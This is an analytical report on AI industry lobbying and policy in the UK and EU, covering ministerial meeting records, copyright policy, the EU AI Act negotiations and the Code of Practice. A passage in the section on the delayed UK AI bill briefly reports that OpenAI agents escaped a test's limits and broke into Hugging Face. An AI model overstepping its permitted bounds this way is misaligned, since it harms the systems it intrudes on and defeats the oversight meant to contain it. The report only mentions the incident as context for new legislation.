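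The lawsuits have also produced better records than the accord did. The government had to justify the designation to judges, who tested its reasoning and published their own. If Anthropic had accepted the Pentagon's terms privately, the public might never have learned what the company had asked for.

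## UK ministers' meetings, the AI Opportunities Action Plan and copyright

Britain's ministerial transparency returns name the companies that ministers meet. For AI, the most useful returns came from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which led on AI policy until the government abolished it in July 2026. Journalists have used them to show that technology companies meet ministers often. The companies had mixed results over the same period. Ministers accepted every recommendation in the AI Opportunities Action Plan, dropped a copyright proposal that many developers supported, and did not introduce a promised law on the most powerful models.

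### Counting the meetings

The Guardian published the widest count in January 2026, covering two years of meetings up to October 2025. Ministers met technology companies more than once per working day, which implies at least 500 meetings, and more than 100 were with Google. Child safety groups had a small fraction of that access, according to the Resilient Media for Democracy Observatory's summary of the analysis (2026). The two years began about nine months before Labour won the July 2024 election, so the total covers two governments.

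*Revealed*, from the investigative newsletter Democracy for Sale, and Tech.eu's *UK Tech Minister “too cosy” with Google and Amazon* (2025) cover shorter periods and specific companies.

| Source | Period | Whose meetings | With whom | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Guardian | Two years to October 2025 | Ministers | Technology companies | More than one per working day |
| Democracy for Sale | July to December 2024 | Ministers | Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft | 90 |
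| Democracy for Sale | July to December 2024 | Senior officials in two departments | The same five companies | 47 |
| Democracy for Sale | July to December 2024 | Ministers | Two lobby groups, techUK and the Startup Coalition | 24 |
| Tech.eu | January to March 2025 | The technology secretary, Peter Kyle | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI | 15 |

Democracy for Sale's headline total of 161 is the sum of its three counts, and ministers' meetings with the five companies make up just over half of it. The five include Apple but not OpenAI or Anthropic, so the total is a better measure of access by large technology companies than by frontier developers.

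Anyone can check the Tech.eu figure against the file DSIT (2025) published. Its count of 15 meetings excludes a Google diversity event where Kyle spoke, a roundtable whose 30 guests included Google and Meta executives, and a meeting with Isomorphic, a drug discovery company that shares a parent company with Google. These exclusions are reasonable, but another journalist could reasonably have included all three, for a total of 18.

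Kyle had held only ten meetings with the same seven companies in the previous quarter. Four of the 15 meetings took place in the week before he launched the government's AI plan, four on the first day of the Paris AI summit in February, and three during a trip to San Francisco in March. Without the launch, the summit and the trip, he would probably have met the companies less often, even if his relationship with them had been just as close.

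Roundtables are harder to count. The file from DSIT (2026) has ten rows for Kyle's successor, Liz Kendall, dated 26 November 2025, the day of the Budget. All ten give the purpose as "Discuss industry reaction post Budget announcement", and two are for the software company Sage. Kendall may have made ten phone calls or held one group call. A single row for 5 February 2025 covers a discussion of copyright between the junior minister Feryal Clark and 14 organisations, including OpenAI, Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. Counting rows gives ten meetings for the Budget and one for copyright, but counting each organisation separately gives 14 for copyright.

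Two of those 14 organisations were techUK and the Startup Coalition. Companies can make their case through such groups without being named in the files, so counting only named companies misses some of their access. But adding every trade body meeting to a company's total would overstate its access, because techUK's members also include firms that don't develop AI.

Some meetings appear twice because two ministers attended. Kyle and Clark both listed a roundtable on copyright with the creative industries on 10 March 2025. Its entry names 20 people but not their employers, so a search for a newspaper group or record label would not find it. The name column for a February reception at Downing Street contains only "AI Event".

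The stated purposes of meetings are often too vague to connect a meeting to a decision, or to show whether a company asked for a change in the law. Microsoft met Kendall in October 2025 to discuss the "UK Tech landscape", and many companies met the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, to discuss "the UK's AI ecosystem".

Quarterly publication also means the details arrive too late for people who want to respond. The government's consultation on AI and copyright closed on 25 February 2025, before DSIT could publish its return for that quarter, so respondents could not learn from the returns that Clark had discussed the subject with the largest American developers. DSIT last updated the file in August, more than five months after the consultation closed.

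Counting meetings became harder still in July 2026, when Andy Burnham became prime minister and the government announced that it would abolish DSIT. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Machinery of government changes* (2026) lists the Cabinet Office, the business department and the culture department as dividing DSIT's work. A fall in meetings at one of them could simply mean that another department had taken over the subject.

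### Are the meetings a problem?

DSIT told Tech.eu that it made "no apologies for regularly engaging with the sector", which employs nearly two million people in Britain. It credited this engagement with helping to attract £44 billion of investment in AI. But meeting records cannot show how much the companies would have invested without the meetings.

A Labour source defended Kyle to The Guardian in May 2025, saying that he was also meeting inventors, campaigners, victims and academics and adding, "That's the job." The files partly support this defence. In early 2025 Kyle twice met Ian Russell, who campaigns for online safety, and visited a charity that works to remove images of child sexual abuse from the internet. A technology secretary who refused to meet technology companies would also be badly informed.

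The more serious complaint is that others can't get the same access. Tim Flagg, who runs the trade body UKAI, objected in The Guardian's *Minister accused over surge in meetings with US big tech firms* that the government was not hearing from smaller British AI businesses. Gina Neff, a professor of responsible AI, told Democracy for Sale that many people in civil society found this government harder to talk to about technology than the last one. Testing these complaints would require a list of the meetings ministers refused, which departments do not publish.

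### The AI Opportunities Action Plan

On 6 January 2025 Kyle met Anthropic, Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD to discuss the objectives of the AI Opportunities Action Plan. He met Google the next day, then Amazon Web Services and the data centre company Nscale on 8 January. The plan came out on 13 January. Several of these companies stood to gain from its promises on computing infrastructure, so the timing could suggest they helped shape the text.

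The earlier records make this unlikely. Kyle commissioned the plan in July 2024 from Matt Clifford, a technology entrepreneur who announced a move to Anthropic two years later. Clifford was due to deliver his recommendations in September 2024, according to a government press release. If he kept roughly to that timetable, he had finished most of the work months before the January meetings. The meetings look more like pre-launch briefings, although the phrase "to discuss the objectives" does not rule out late changes.

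The companies could also have tried to influence the government's response, which Kyle published on the same day as the plan. But ministers accepted all 50 recommendations, according to Clifford Chance's *Unpacking the UK's AI Action Plan* (2025), so lobbying at that stage could have succeeded only by persuading them to accept a recommendation they had meant to reject. Only an earlier draft of the response could show whether that happened.

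Clark met nine other organisations about the plan in the same week, on 9 and 10 January, including the Trades Union Congress and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society. If Anthropic's meeting were proof of influence, the same would be true of the unions' meeting. The meetings were not equal, however, because Kyle, the senior minister, met only companies about the plan that week, while Clark met two companies, two industry groups and five other organisations.

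Industry had a much better opportunity to shape the plan in 2024. Officials promised in the terms of reference for the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2024) that the work would draw on academic and business research and on interviews with experts from industry, academia, government, regulators and civil society. Clifford was not a minister, so ministers' returns omit his interviews, which are the contacts most likely to have influenced the recommendations.

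Kyle met Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, for 25 minutes on 24 July 2024, two days before officials published the terms of reference. According to a note of the meeting that Democracy for Sale obtained under freedom of information law, Hassabis agreed to act as an industry "sense check" on the government's work on AI opportunities, legislation and safety. Google had 46 meetings with ministers and senior officials in the second half of the year, more than any other technology company.

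This note is stronger evidence than any of the January entries because it predates Clifford's recommendations and describes a continuing role that covered the same subject. However, it contains no advice from Hassabis that a researcher could compare with the plan. To show influence, a researcher would need Clifford's interview notes or his September draft, and would have to find a recommendation that changed after a company commented on it.

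In July 2026 the government moved responsibility for AI strategy to the Cabinet Office. A prime ministerial adviser on AI supports a new AI Taskforce there, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). As with Clifford, a company's meeting with that adviser without a minister present would not appear in a list of ministers' meetings.

### Amazon and the competition regulator

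In September 2024 Kyle and the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, held a video call with four executives from Amazon Web Services. Officials described it as an introductory meeting about government priorities on "tech, competition, and online safety", but another document that Democracy for Sale obtained shows that this description left out a lot.

During the call, the company's chief executive, Matt Garman, asked for the ministers' views on the Competition and Markets Authority. The regulator was then investigating Amazon's position in cloud computing and its investment in Anthropic. Kyle acknowledged that the regulator was independent but said that ministers and their advisers spoke to it regularly. He called himself the "sector's champion" and said he "would advocate" for Amazon.

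Later that month the regulator announced that it would not pursue its investigation into the Anthropic investment. The timing is consistent with Kyle having intervened, but equally consistent with the regulator reaching its own conclusion on a case it was already examining. Democracy for Sale does not report any message from Kyle to the regulator about the case, and the investigation into cloud computing continued. The note is good evidence that a minister offered to help a company under investigation, but weak evidence that he changed the result.

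Democracy for Sale reports that officials had heavily redacted many of the documents. The redacted text could equally include a minister's refusal or a further promise.

### AI and copyright

In December 2024 the government consulted the public on four options for the law on training AI models with copyrighted works. It preferred the option that would have let developers copy works for training unless the owner opted out. DSIT's *Copyright and artificial intelligence statement of progress* (2025) gives the results from the online survey, which supplied 10,112 of about 11,500 responses.

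| Option | Support in the online survey |
|---|---|
| 0. Leave the law as it is | 7% |
| 1. Require a licence in all cases | 88% |
| 2. Let developers use works, with no opt-out | 0.5% |
| 3. Let developers use works unless owners opt out, with transparency measures (the government's preference) | 3% |

The remaining 1.5 percent gave no preference. Most respondents from the technology sector favoured options 2 and 3, but creators and their industries greatly outnumbered them.

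More than 3,000 responses used template letters or survey answers that campaigners had circulated. Even if all of these had come through the online survey and supported option 1, removing them would leave that option with more than 80 percent, so the templates don't explain the result. But the figures are a poor guide to what the general public wanted, because people chose whether to respond, and those whose income depended on copyright had the strongest reason to.

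Critics saw the original proposal as a clear case of industry influence. *Labour's open door to big tech leaves critics crying foul*, a Guardian analysis, reports that large technology companies had built relationships with Labour before the election, which would have given them time to make their case before the consultation began. But the EU already allowed data mining under certain conditions, so British officials could have taken the idea from there. No published draft or letter shows that a developer suggested the opt-out.

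There is better evidence that opponents changed the policy. The Guardian reported that by April 2025 ministers had drawn up concessions after protests from artists including Elton John and Paul McCartney. The Lords and the Commons then repeatedly disagreed over copyright amendments to a data bill. The dispute ended when the government agreed to publish a report and an economic assessment by 18 March 2026, according to Slaughter and May's *UK government opts out of its previously preferred proposal* (2026).

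In its *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the UK government dropped the opt-out as its preferred option. It cited the strong views in the consultation, gaps in the evidence, and rapid change in the AI industry and in other countries. This explanation is not conclusive, because governments like to present a retreat as listening to the public, but it is consistent with the timeline of protests, concessions and votes. The White House never gave a comparable account of how comments affected its AI Action Plan.

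Creators also had good access to ministers by then. All three of Kendall's meetings on "AI and copyright" in the last quarter of 2025 were with Universal Music, Sony Music and Elton John. Developers may have raised the subject in meetings with vaguer titles. Totals for "technology companies" leave out the meetings their opponents had with the same minister about the same decision.

Creators fared better and developers worse than they would have under the government's original proposal, but neither side has gained anything over existing law, because the government has not changed it. Most respondents wanted compulsory licensing and did not get it. Developers may also have lost little in practice, since they can train their models in countries with looser rules. Some people in the AI and research sectors had also disliked the proposed opt-out, because they thought it stricter than the rules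 abroad.

By late 2026 the government had promised several further steps and completed few of them. In August it told petitioners that it would look at best practice on disclosing training data (Phelan, *Protect creators' rights*). In October Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the Commons culture committee, asked which minister was now responsible for AI and copyright. She also asked about a consultation on digital replicas of people that ministers had planned for the summer (House of Commons, *AI and copyright*, 2026). On 30 November the performers' union Equity published a letter in which actors including Ian McKellen and Kate Winslet called for a right to object to such replicas (Inquisitr, *Ian McKellen and Kate Winslet sign letter seeking AI replica rights*, 2026).

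The courts may settle part of the dispute first. Getty Images lost its main copyright claim against the developer Stability AI in the High Court in 2025 and took the case to the Court of Appeal in November 2026. Pinsent Masons cautions in *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* that the appeal will leave other questions open.

### Agreements with developers

Anthropic appears four times in Kyle's entries for early 2025. After the January meeting about the Action Plan, Kyle met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 10 February to discuss a planned memorandum of understanding, which they signed three days later. Five weeks after that, he met Anthropic again to discuss subjects that included AI regulation and public-private partnership. The company was by then both a partner of the government and a likely target of new rules.

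The government signed similar memorandums with OpenAI in July 2025 and with Google DeepMind that December. These agreements are unusual evidence because each company had to accept the wording before signing, and so had a say in the text. But they mainly set out intentions to work together, and signing one does not show that a company changed any wider policy.

This cooperation matters more because Britain has no law that makes developers share their models. The AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI, depends on companies' consent. MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee praised the institute's work in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), but warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to a model before release or the disclosure of incidents. A developer can therefore influence what the government knows about its models by deciding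 what to share.

### The delayed AI bill

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful AI models. The Conservatives had chosen not to legislate on AI, though they were rumoured late in their time in office to be planning a law on frontier models, according to Taylor Wessing's *UK government's AI SWOT analysis is heavily in favour of AI opportunities* (2025). More than two years after the election, Labour had not introduced its bill.

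The delay suited any developer that wanted to avoid binding rules, and developers had chances to ask for it. Regulation was a listed topic when Kyle met Anthropic and Nvidia in March 2025, and when Narayan met OpenAI that October. But the meeting entries do not give the companies' positions, and none of Kyle's entries for early 2025 mentions an AI bill.

A bill that never appears is also harder to study than one that changes, because researchers have no successive drafts to compare and no vote to explain. Ministers had their own reasons to wait. They wanted AI to drive economic growth, and in May 2025 the prime minister, Keir Starmer, was seeking a technology-focused trade deal with the United States, where most frontier developers are based. Internal papers recording the reasons for each postponement would help researchers separate these motives from the influence of lobbying.

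Ministers became more willing to legislate in autumn 2026. In July, OpenAI agents had escaped the limits of a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked whether voluntary commitments were still enough (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Narayan (2026) told another committee chair on 23 September that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions" under consideration. Three weeks later, he promised to "legislate wherever necessary" (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026).

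On 19 October, the government proposed an amendment to an existing cyber security bill. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes very broad powers to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. If Parliament approves these powers, developers that wanted to stay free of British rules will only have delayed them. The Hugging Face incident and the change of prime minister both came shortly before this shift, and either could have contributed to it.

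The amendment is still much narrower than the law Labour promised. On 18 November *Guardrails for growth*, a report by MPs, found that Britain had no legislative framework for the safety of frontier AI. It listed ten gaps, including the lack of legal powers to access models or stop their release. The government plans to set the details of the cyber security measures through secondary legislation and to consult industry on them, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Parliament can rarely amend secondary legislation, so developers may find it easier to shape those details than the bill.

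## The EU's rules for general-purpose AI models

The EU passed binding rules for powerful AI models while Britain kept postponing its own. The rules are part of the AI Act, the EU's general AI law, and cover general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks and be built into other companies' products. The Commission, the Council and the Parliament each published a version before agreeing the final law, so anyone can trace when a duty was added, weakened or removed. A Code of Practice, finished in July 2025, details how developers can comply.

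The main dispute was over whether the companies that build general-purpose models or the companies that use them should have to meet the law's requirements. The Commission's first draft regulated AI by its use, with strict requirements for high-risk uses such as hiring and almost none for spam filters. A general-purpose model can do both, so it did not fit either category. Google and Microsoft wanted the requirements to apply to whichever company used a model for a high-risk purpose. Their critics replied that this would make small European firms responsible for models they had not built.

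### Four versions of the law

| Issue | Commission proposal, April 2021 | Council position, December 2022 | Parliament position, June 2023 | Final law, agreed December 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | No separate rules | General-purpose systems that could have high-risk uses | All "foundation models" | All general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most powerful |
| Controlling risks | High-risk uses only | Some high-risk requirements, details left to the Commission | Developers identify and reduce foreseeable risks, involving independent experts | Most powerful models only: testing, risk reduction, incident reports |
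| Copyright | Nothing | Nothing | Summary of copyrighted training data, for models that generate content | Copyright policy and public summary of training content |
| Openly released models | Nothing | No special exemption | No exemption | Exempt from some documentation duties, unless among the most powerful |

The final law presumes that a model is among the most powerful if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a campaign group that investigates corporate lobbying, objected that only OpenAI's GPT-4 had reached this threshold at the time. But developers keep using more computing power, so the threshold covers more models over time unless the Commission changes it.

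The group called the outcome a major victory for the largest technology companies. This is reasonable if the outcome is compared with the Parliament's text, which imposed risk duties on every foundation model. But developers lost relative to the 2021 proposal, because they went from having no duties of their own to having several.

### The Council postpones the details

France held the Council's rotating presidency in the first half of 2022, so it drafted compromises between governments. Its June draft would have made developers of general-purpose systems meet some of the high-risk requirements before selling those systems. Schyns (2023), in *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine*, a Corporate Europe Observatory report, cites minutes of a Council meeting that May at which some governments welcomed the idea and others wanted general-purpose AI left out. Several governments therefore opposed the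 requirements before most of the lobbying that Schyns documents on this point.

Google told the Commission in July that general-purpose systems were not high-risk in themselves and that some of the requirements would be difficult or impossible to meet. In September OpenAI sent Commission and Council officials a seven-page paper making a similar case. "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," the company wrote (quoted in eDiscovery Today, *OpenAI Lobbied*, 2023). The paper became public when *TIME* magazine obtained it the following year. Perrigo (2023) contrasted it with the company's public calls for stronger safeguards in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*.

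The Council soon retreated from the French plan. *The Dynamics of Regulatory Decision-Making for General Purpose AI* (Wang, 2025), an undergraduate thesis at Peking University, reconstructs the negotiations from drafts, company papers and press reports. Wang dates the retreat to late September 2022, when a new draft kept the duties in principle but left the Commission to settle the details about 18 months after the law took effect. Governments adopted this approach in December.

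The order of events limits which lobbying could have caused the postponement. Google's objections came early enough. OpenAI's paper arrived in the same month as the postponement, so it could have been just in time or slightly too late. Wang dates a US government paper against the duties and an open letter from Microsoft and others to October and November. On that dating, they may have helped to keep the postponement in the text, but they came too late to have caused it. Schyns places the US paper in September, though its title describes it as a response to that month's revisions.

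Wang dates OpenAI's paper to May 2023, apparently using the date in the Commission's filing reference. The error matters because, if OpenAI had sent the paper then, it could not have affected the Council's position.

The companies did not get everything they asked for. Microsoft saw no need for a section on general-purpose AI, but the Council kept one.

### The Parliament and the 565 meetings

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while MEPs were still working on the Parliament's version of the AI Act. The best-known lobbying figure from this period is Corporate Europe Observatory's claim, reported by the business news site PYMNTS, that MEPs had held at least 565 meetings with business interests on the Act.

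The data behind the claim cover more than the Act. Schyns counted 1,012 meetings, recorded by MEPs up to mid-January 2023, whose descriptions mentioned AI or the Parliament's special committee on it. Companies accounted for 391 and trade associations for 174, together 56 percent of the total. Civil society groups had 130, and academics and think tanks had 127. Google had the most meetings of any organisation, with 28, followed by the consumer group BEUC with 18 and Microsoft with 14.

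Siemens and Bosch were also in the top ten. Manufacturers that build AI models into their products may want the models' developers to carry more of the legal burden, so some of the 565 meetings could have been with companies that opposed the developers' position. The total also includes meetings unrelated to general-purpose models.

In other respects the count is probably too low. At the time, only the MEPs leading work on a law had to publish their meetings, and none in the far-right Identity and Democracy group had recorded any on AI. Nobody had to record meetings with MEPs' assistants. One assistant told Schyns that successful lobbyists find these meetings more productive, because assistants and advisers do the drafting.

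MEPs from the centre-right European People's Party and the liberal Renew group held 61 percent of the recorded meetings with companies, but only 23 percent of those with civil society. They also proposed lighter duties for model developers than the Greens and the Left did. Lobbyists may have persuaded these MEPs, or may have chosen to meet politicians who already agreed with them.

Lobbying of the Parliament peaked in March 2023, when the MEPs leading the negotiations proposed treating systems like ChatGPT as high-risk. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte*, published that November, counts 67 meetings on AI in March. The American Chamber of Commerce had seven, and Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had four each. By June the Parliament had dropped the high-risk label and written separate duties for foundation models.

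Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, regards this as a success for the lobbyists because it compares the June text with the March proposal. Wang compares the June text with the Council's position instead, and sees its much stricter duties as proof that MEPs resisted the lobbyists.

OpenAI had encouraged the creation of a separate category for foundation models, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI's lobbying efforts*. Sarah Chander of the advocacy group European Digital Rights concluded that the company "got what they asked for", International Business Times reported. She was judging the Parliament's position, six months before the final deal. That position still required developers to control risks, document their models and summarise their use of copyrighted material. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in May that the company would leave the EU if it could not comply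 with the Act, but he soon withdrew the threat.

### The final negotiations

The three institutions negotiated the final text between June and December 2023. Corporate Europe Observatory reported in 2024 that 78 percent of senior Commission officials' meetings on AI in 2023 were with corporate interests, but gave no breakdown. Its earlier count was 84 of 97 meetings, or 87 percent. For the share to fall to 78 percent by the end of the year, officials would have needed to hold at least 11 more meetings with other kinds of organisation, having held 13 until then. Officials may have met a wider range of organisations late in the talks, or the group may have changed how it counted.

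Companies had far better access than civil society by either figure. Google alone had 10 meetings with commissioners and their cabinets, while all civil society organisations together had 12.

The decisive change began in the Council, where records of lobbying are most limited. Neither the 565 meetings nor the 78 percent figure covers lobbying there. Much of the evidence about it comes from papers that Corporate Europe Observatory obtained from the Swedish government under freedom of information law.

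These papers are more useful than meeting counts because they contain dated requests. Meta sent governments a 134-page document that set out the three institutions' texts side by side and added its own wording for dozens of provisions. The table compares some of the companies' requests with the final law. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) describes the research exception listed in the table's fifth row.

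| Request to governments, autumn 2023 | Final law | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Google, Microsoft, Meta: no disclosure of copyrighted training material | Public summary of all training content | Refused |
| Google, Microsoft: leave text out of the transparency rules for AI output | Chatbots must identify themselves, and AI-written text must carry a machine-readable mark | Refused |
| Google: no separate tier for advanced models | Extra duties for the most powerful models | Refused |
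| Google, Microsoft, Meta: no reporting of environmental impact | Developers document energy use only | Partly granted |
| Microsoft: exempt models not yet on the market | Exception for models used only in research, development or prototyping | Largely granted |
| Microsoft: no mention of independent experts | No duty to use them | Granted |

In a paper of 13 October, Microsoft called for rules on only the most capable models, four days before the press reported that negotiators were considering a special tier for them. Corporate Europe Observatory concludes that the company had inside knowledge of the talks, and it probably did. Wang adds that Microsoft suggested using computing power to define the tier, as the final law does. But that idea could have come from Washington, since President Biden's executive order of 30 October set a threshold of 10^26 calculations and the Commission proposed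 the same number three weeks later. The negotiators then lowered the threshold to 10^25, which brought more models under the stricter duties.

France, Germany and Italy nearly ended the talks on 9 November, when they opposed any binding rules for foundation models and the Parliament's negotiators walked out. Ten days later the three governments circulated a joint paper proposing voluntary codes of conduct and "model cards", short documents that describe a model and its limits. According to Wang, the Commission offered a compromise the next day that included model cards. Developers had published such cards for years, so the phrase alone would be weak evidence that the Commission copied the joint paper, but the timing makes the paper the most likely source.

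The approaching deadlines also strengthened the governments' position. Spain's presidency of the Council was due to end in December and the European elections were in June, so a long delay could have stopped the law from passing. The negotiators reached a deal on 8 December after a session of about 36 hours. It limited the Parliament's risk duties to the most powerful models but kept binding rules for all general-purpose models, which the three governments had opposed.

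### Who changed the governments' position?

There is strong evidence that the three governments weakened the law, but it is harder to show who influenced them. European start-ups, large American companies and the governments' own industrial plans could each explain their opposition.

Wang credits the start-ups, chiefly Mistral AI in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany. Mistral launched in April 2023 and had only 22 employees, but its leaders dined with President Emmanuel Macron and met the head of the Commission department responsible for the Act. Its main lobbyist, Cédric O, had been France's digital minister until 2022. Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with German ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023, including one with the chancellor, Olaf Scholz, and its founder attended a cabinet retreat. In papers that LobbyControl obtained, the company argued for regulating applications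 rather than models, and the German government took the same view.

France's change of position is the best evidence for this explanation. In 2022 its presidency proposed duties for developers, and O, then a minister, said that Europe needed more regulation. By late 2023 O was arguing against the duties on Mistral's behalf, and France was trying to block them. However, a presidency drafts compromises for all governments, so the 2022 text may not have matched France's own preference. ChatGPT's release in the meantime had also given every government a new reason to want a successful AI company.

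Stanislas Polu, a founder of the French start-up Dust who attended the dinner with Macron, wrote that he had said something one week and seen the state act on it the next. Corporate Europe Observatory quotes this as evidence that the dinner shaped France's position on the Act, but the quoted words don't mention the Act. Polu wrote them in June, five months before France's opposition became public.

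Wang tests three possible reasons why small companies succeeded where large ones had failed: they may have had exclusive access to their governments, used different arguments, or seemed more trustworthy. Wang rejects the second explanation because small and large companies both warned that strict rules would damage European competitiveness, and both made threats. Wang acknowledges that the evidence on trust is indirect, since the thesis includes no interviews with officials.

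The evidence that only the start-ups had access to national governments is weaker than it appears. Wang found few records of American companies lobbying these governments, but few such records exist for anyone. Facebook told the Commission in October 2021 that it was in touch with member states about the Act, and Google, Microsoft and Meta sent governments detailed papers in 2023. The start-ups' contacts may be better known partly because campaign groups investigated them.

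Critics have suggested that Mistral was lobbying for an American company. In February 2024, two months after the deal, Microsoft announced a partnership with Mistral and an investment of €15 million. Green MEPs asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had served as a front. The journalist Luca Bertuzzi reported that people involved in the talks had noticed the American companies' lobbying fade towards the end, as Mistral did their "dirty work". Their lobbying would also have faded if they and Mistral simply wanted the same thing, and no published document shows that Microsoft and Mistral coordinated their lobbying.

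The governments had industrial aims of their own. In an internal memo of April 2023, before Aleph Alpha's run of meetings, the German economy ministry recommended raising its profile on AI. In a briefing for a meeting with Mistral, the Commission noted that 73 percent of foundation models came from the United States and 15 percent from China, and described this dependence as a risk. Officials who thought this way were easy to persuade that strict rules could hurt a promising European developer.

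Business preferences recorded before the start-ups became prominent offer some support for this explanation. Tallberg and colleagues found that in the Commission's 2020 consultation, three years before Mistral existed, businesses in countries with stronger commercial AI sectors were less favourable to strict rules. On the study's five-point scale, the predicted business score fell from about 4.4 in countries with the weakest sectors to 4.1 in those with the strongest.

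But the study measured what organisations wanted, not what governments wanted or who influenced them. Respondents were also not asked who should carry the duties. A company could rate human oversight as very important and still want its customers to be responsible for it, which was the position Google and Microsoft took on high-risk requirements.

A combination of these explanations fits the evidence best. France and Germany wanted national AI companies to succeed. In Mistral and Aleph Alpha they had specific companies to protect, and those companies gave them specific provisions to oppose. It is not known whether the governments would have opposed the rules anyway. French and German position papers from before June 2023 could help answer this, especially if they already rejected duties on models.

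Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, called the final Act "perfectly manageable", and Aleph Alpha's founder, Jonas Andrulis, said it was fine after improvements "on the finish line". These remarks show that both start-ups could accept the law, but they are not evidence that the companies wrote it.

### The Code of Practice

The Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, but it leaves open which risks to examine and how to test for them. The Code of Practice fills in these details. Signing the Code is voluntary and does not change a company's legal duties, but it gives the company a simpler way to show that it complies.

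Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups set up by the Commission's AI Office. They published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final version on 10 July 2025. Nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities, civil society and elsewhere could comment on the drafts. Model developers could also attend separate workshops with the chairs and vice-chairs.

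Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl objected to this arrangement in a joint report in April 2025. They argued that large technology companies had "structural advantages" from early in the process, as quoted in Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants*. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* cites a confidential paper in which Meta attacked the second draft as "regulatory overreach".

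The Commission had explained the workshops when it set out the drafting process, saying that the Code was addressed mainly to developers and that other participants would receive minutes. The Act also allows the AI Office to invite all developers to help draw up a code, while giving civil society and academics a supporting role. These reasons for giving developers more access do not contradict the campaigners' claim that developers had it.

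Some commitments in the Code became weaker during drafting, though the extra access may not have been the cause. The second draft required developers of the most powerful models to assess the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination, and the third moved this risk to an optional list. Under the final version, developers are to consider risks to fundamental rights when looking for serious dangers, but there are only four risks they must always assess: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. The experts also dropped a commitment to check the copyright status of training data obtained from other organisations.

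These changes followed Meta's complaint about the second draft, but nearly 1,000 other participants had also had the chance to comment.

The Code's rules on independent testing are stricter than the Act's. Microsoft had asked negotiators to remove references to independent experts from the Act, and the final law does not require developers to use them. The Code requires outside evaluators for the most powerful models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer cannot find a qualified evaluator. Anyone judging Microsoft's success by the Act alone would miss that the Code partly reversed it. The stricter Code also runs against the expectation, based on research by Dür and colleagues, that companies would find technical guidance easier to shape than a law.

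More than 20 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, had signed the Code by August 2025, when the Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, not those on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. Its refusal is good evidence that, despite the workshops and months of lobbying, the experts kept commitments that a major developer opposed.

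## The EU Digital Omnibus

In November 2025, three months after the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply, the European Commission proposed loosening other parts of the Act. The proposal was part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, which would also amend the EU's laws on personal data, cookies and data sharing. The Commission said the package would simplify the rules and help European companies compete. Critics said it favoured American technology companies, and two campaign groups compared the Commission's text with what those companies had requested.

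### What the EU has adopted

The Commission split the package into separate bills, and the Parliament and the Council finished the AI bill in under eight months. MEPs approved it in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to a European Parliament press release. It became law as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) and took effect on 27 July, six days before the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to start.

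The new law postpones those duties and lightens several others, but it also bans companies from selling AI systems intended to create child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban, which has applied since 2 December 2026, also covers general image generators that foreseeably produce such material and lack adequate safeguards.

The Council agreed its position on the data bill on 21 October 2026, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*). The Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and only then can the two institutions negotiate a final text. A third bill, on digital wallets for businesses, was also before the Parliament in June.

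### Matching requests to text

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back* (2026) came out in January, when both bills were at an early stage. It examines eight changes the Commission proposed and sets out the proposed amendment to the law for all of them except the delay of the AI Act. For each change, it describes the harm the two groups expect and quotes companies or trade associations that had asked for something similar. The quotations come from submissions to the Commission, papers in Germany's lobbying register and letters to governments.

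The Good Lobby counts seven of the eight changes as closely matching what large technology companies wanted. The eighth concerns automated decisions, such as refusing a loan without human involvement. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl attribute that change mainly to insurers, which suggests the two groups did not blame technology companies for everything.

The agreement between the Commission's proposals and companies' requests is real, but the groups' method makes it easy to find. They started with the proposed changes and looked for companies that wanted them, so requests the Commission ignored rarely appear. A fairer test would list everything Google asked for and count how much of it reached the text.

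Some of the matches are also loose. Google wanted the EU to delete its cookie rule or, failing that, add more exceptions, so almost any relaxation would have matched one request or the other. In August 2025 Google asked the German government to let companies refuse people's requests for their own data when answering would take disproportionate effort. The Commission instead proposed a version that Germany itself had lobbied for, which would let companies refuse people who "abuse" the right to access their data for unrelated purposes.

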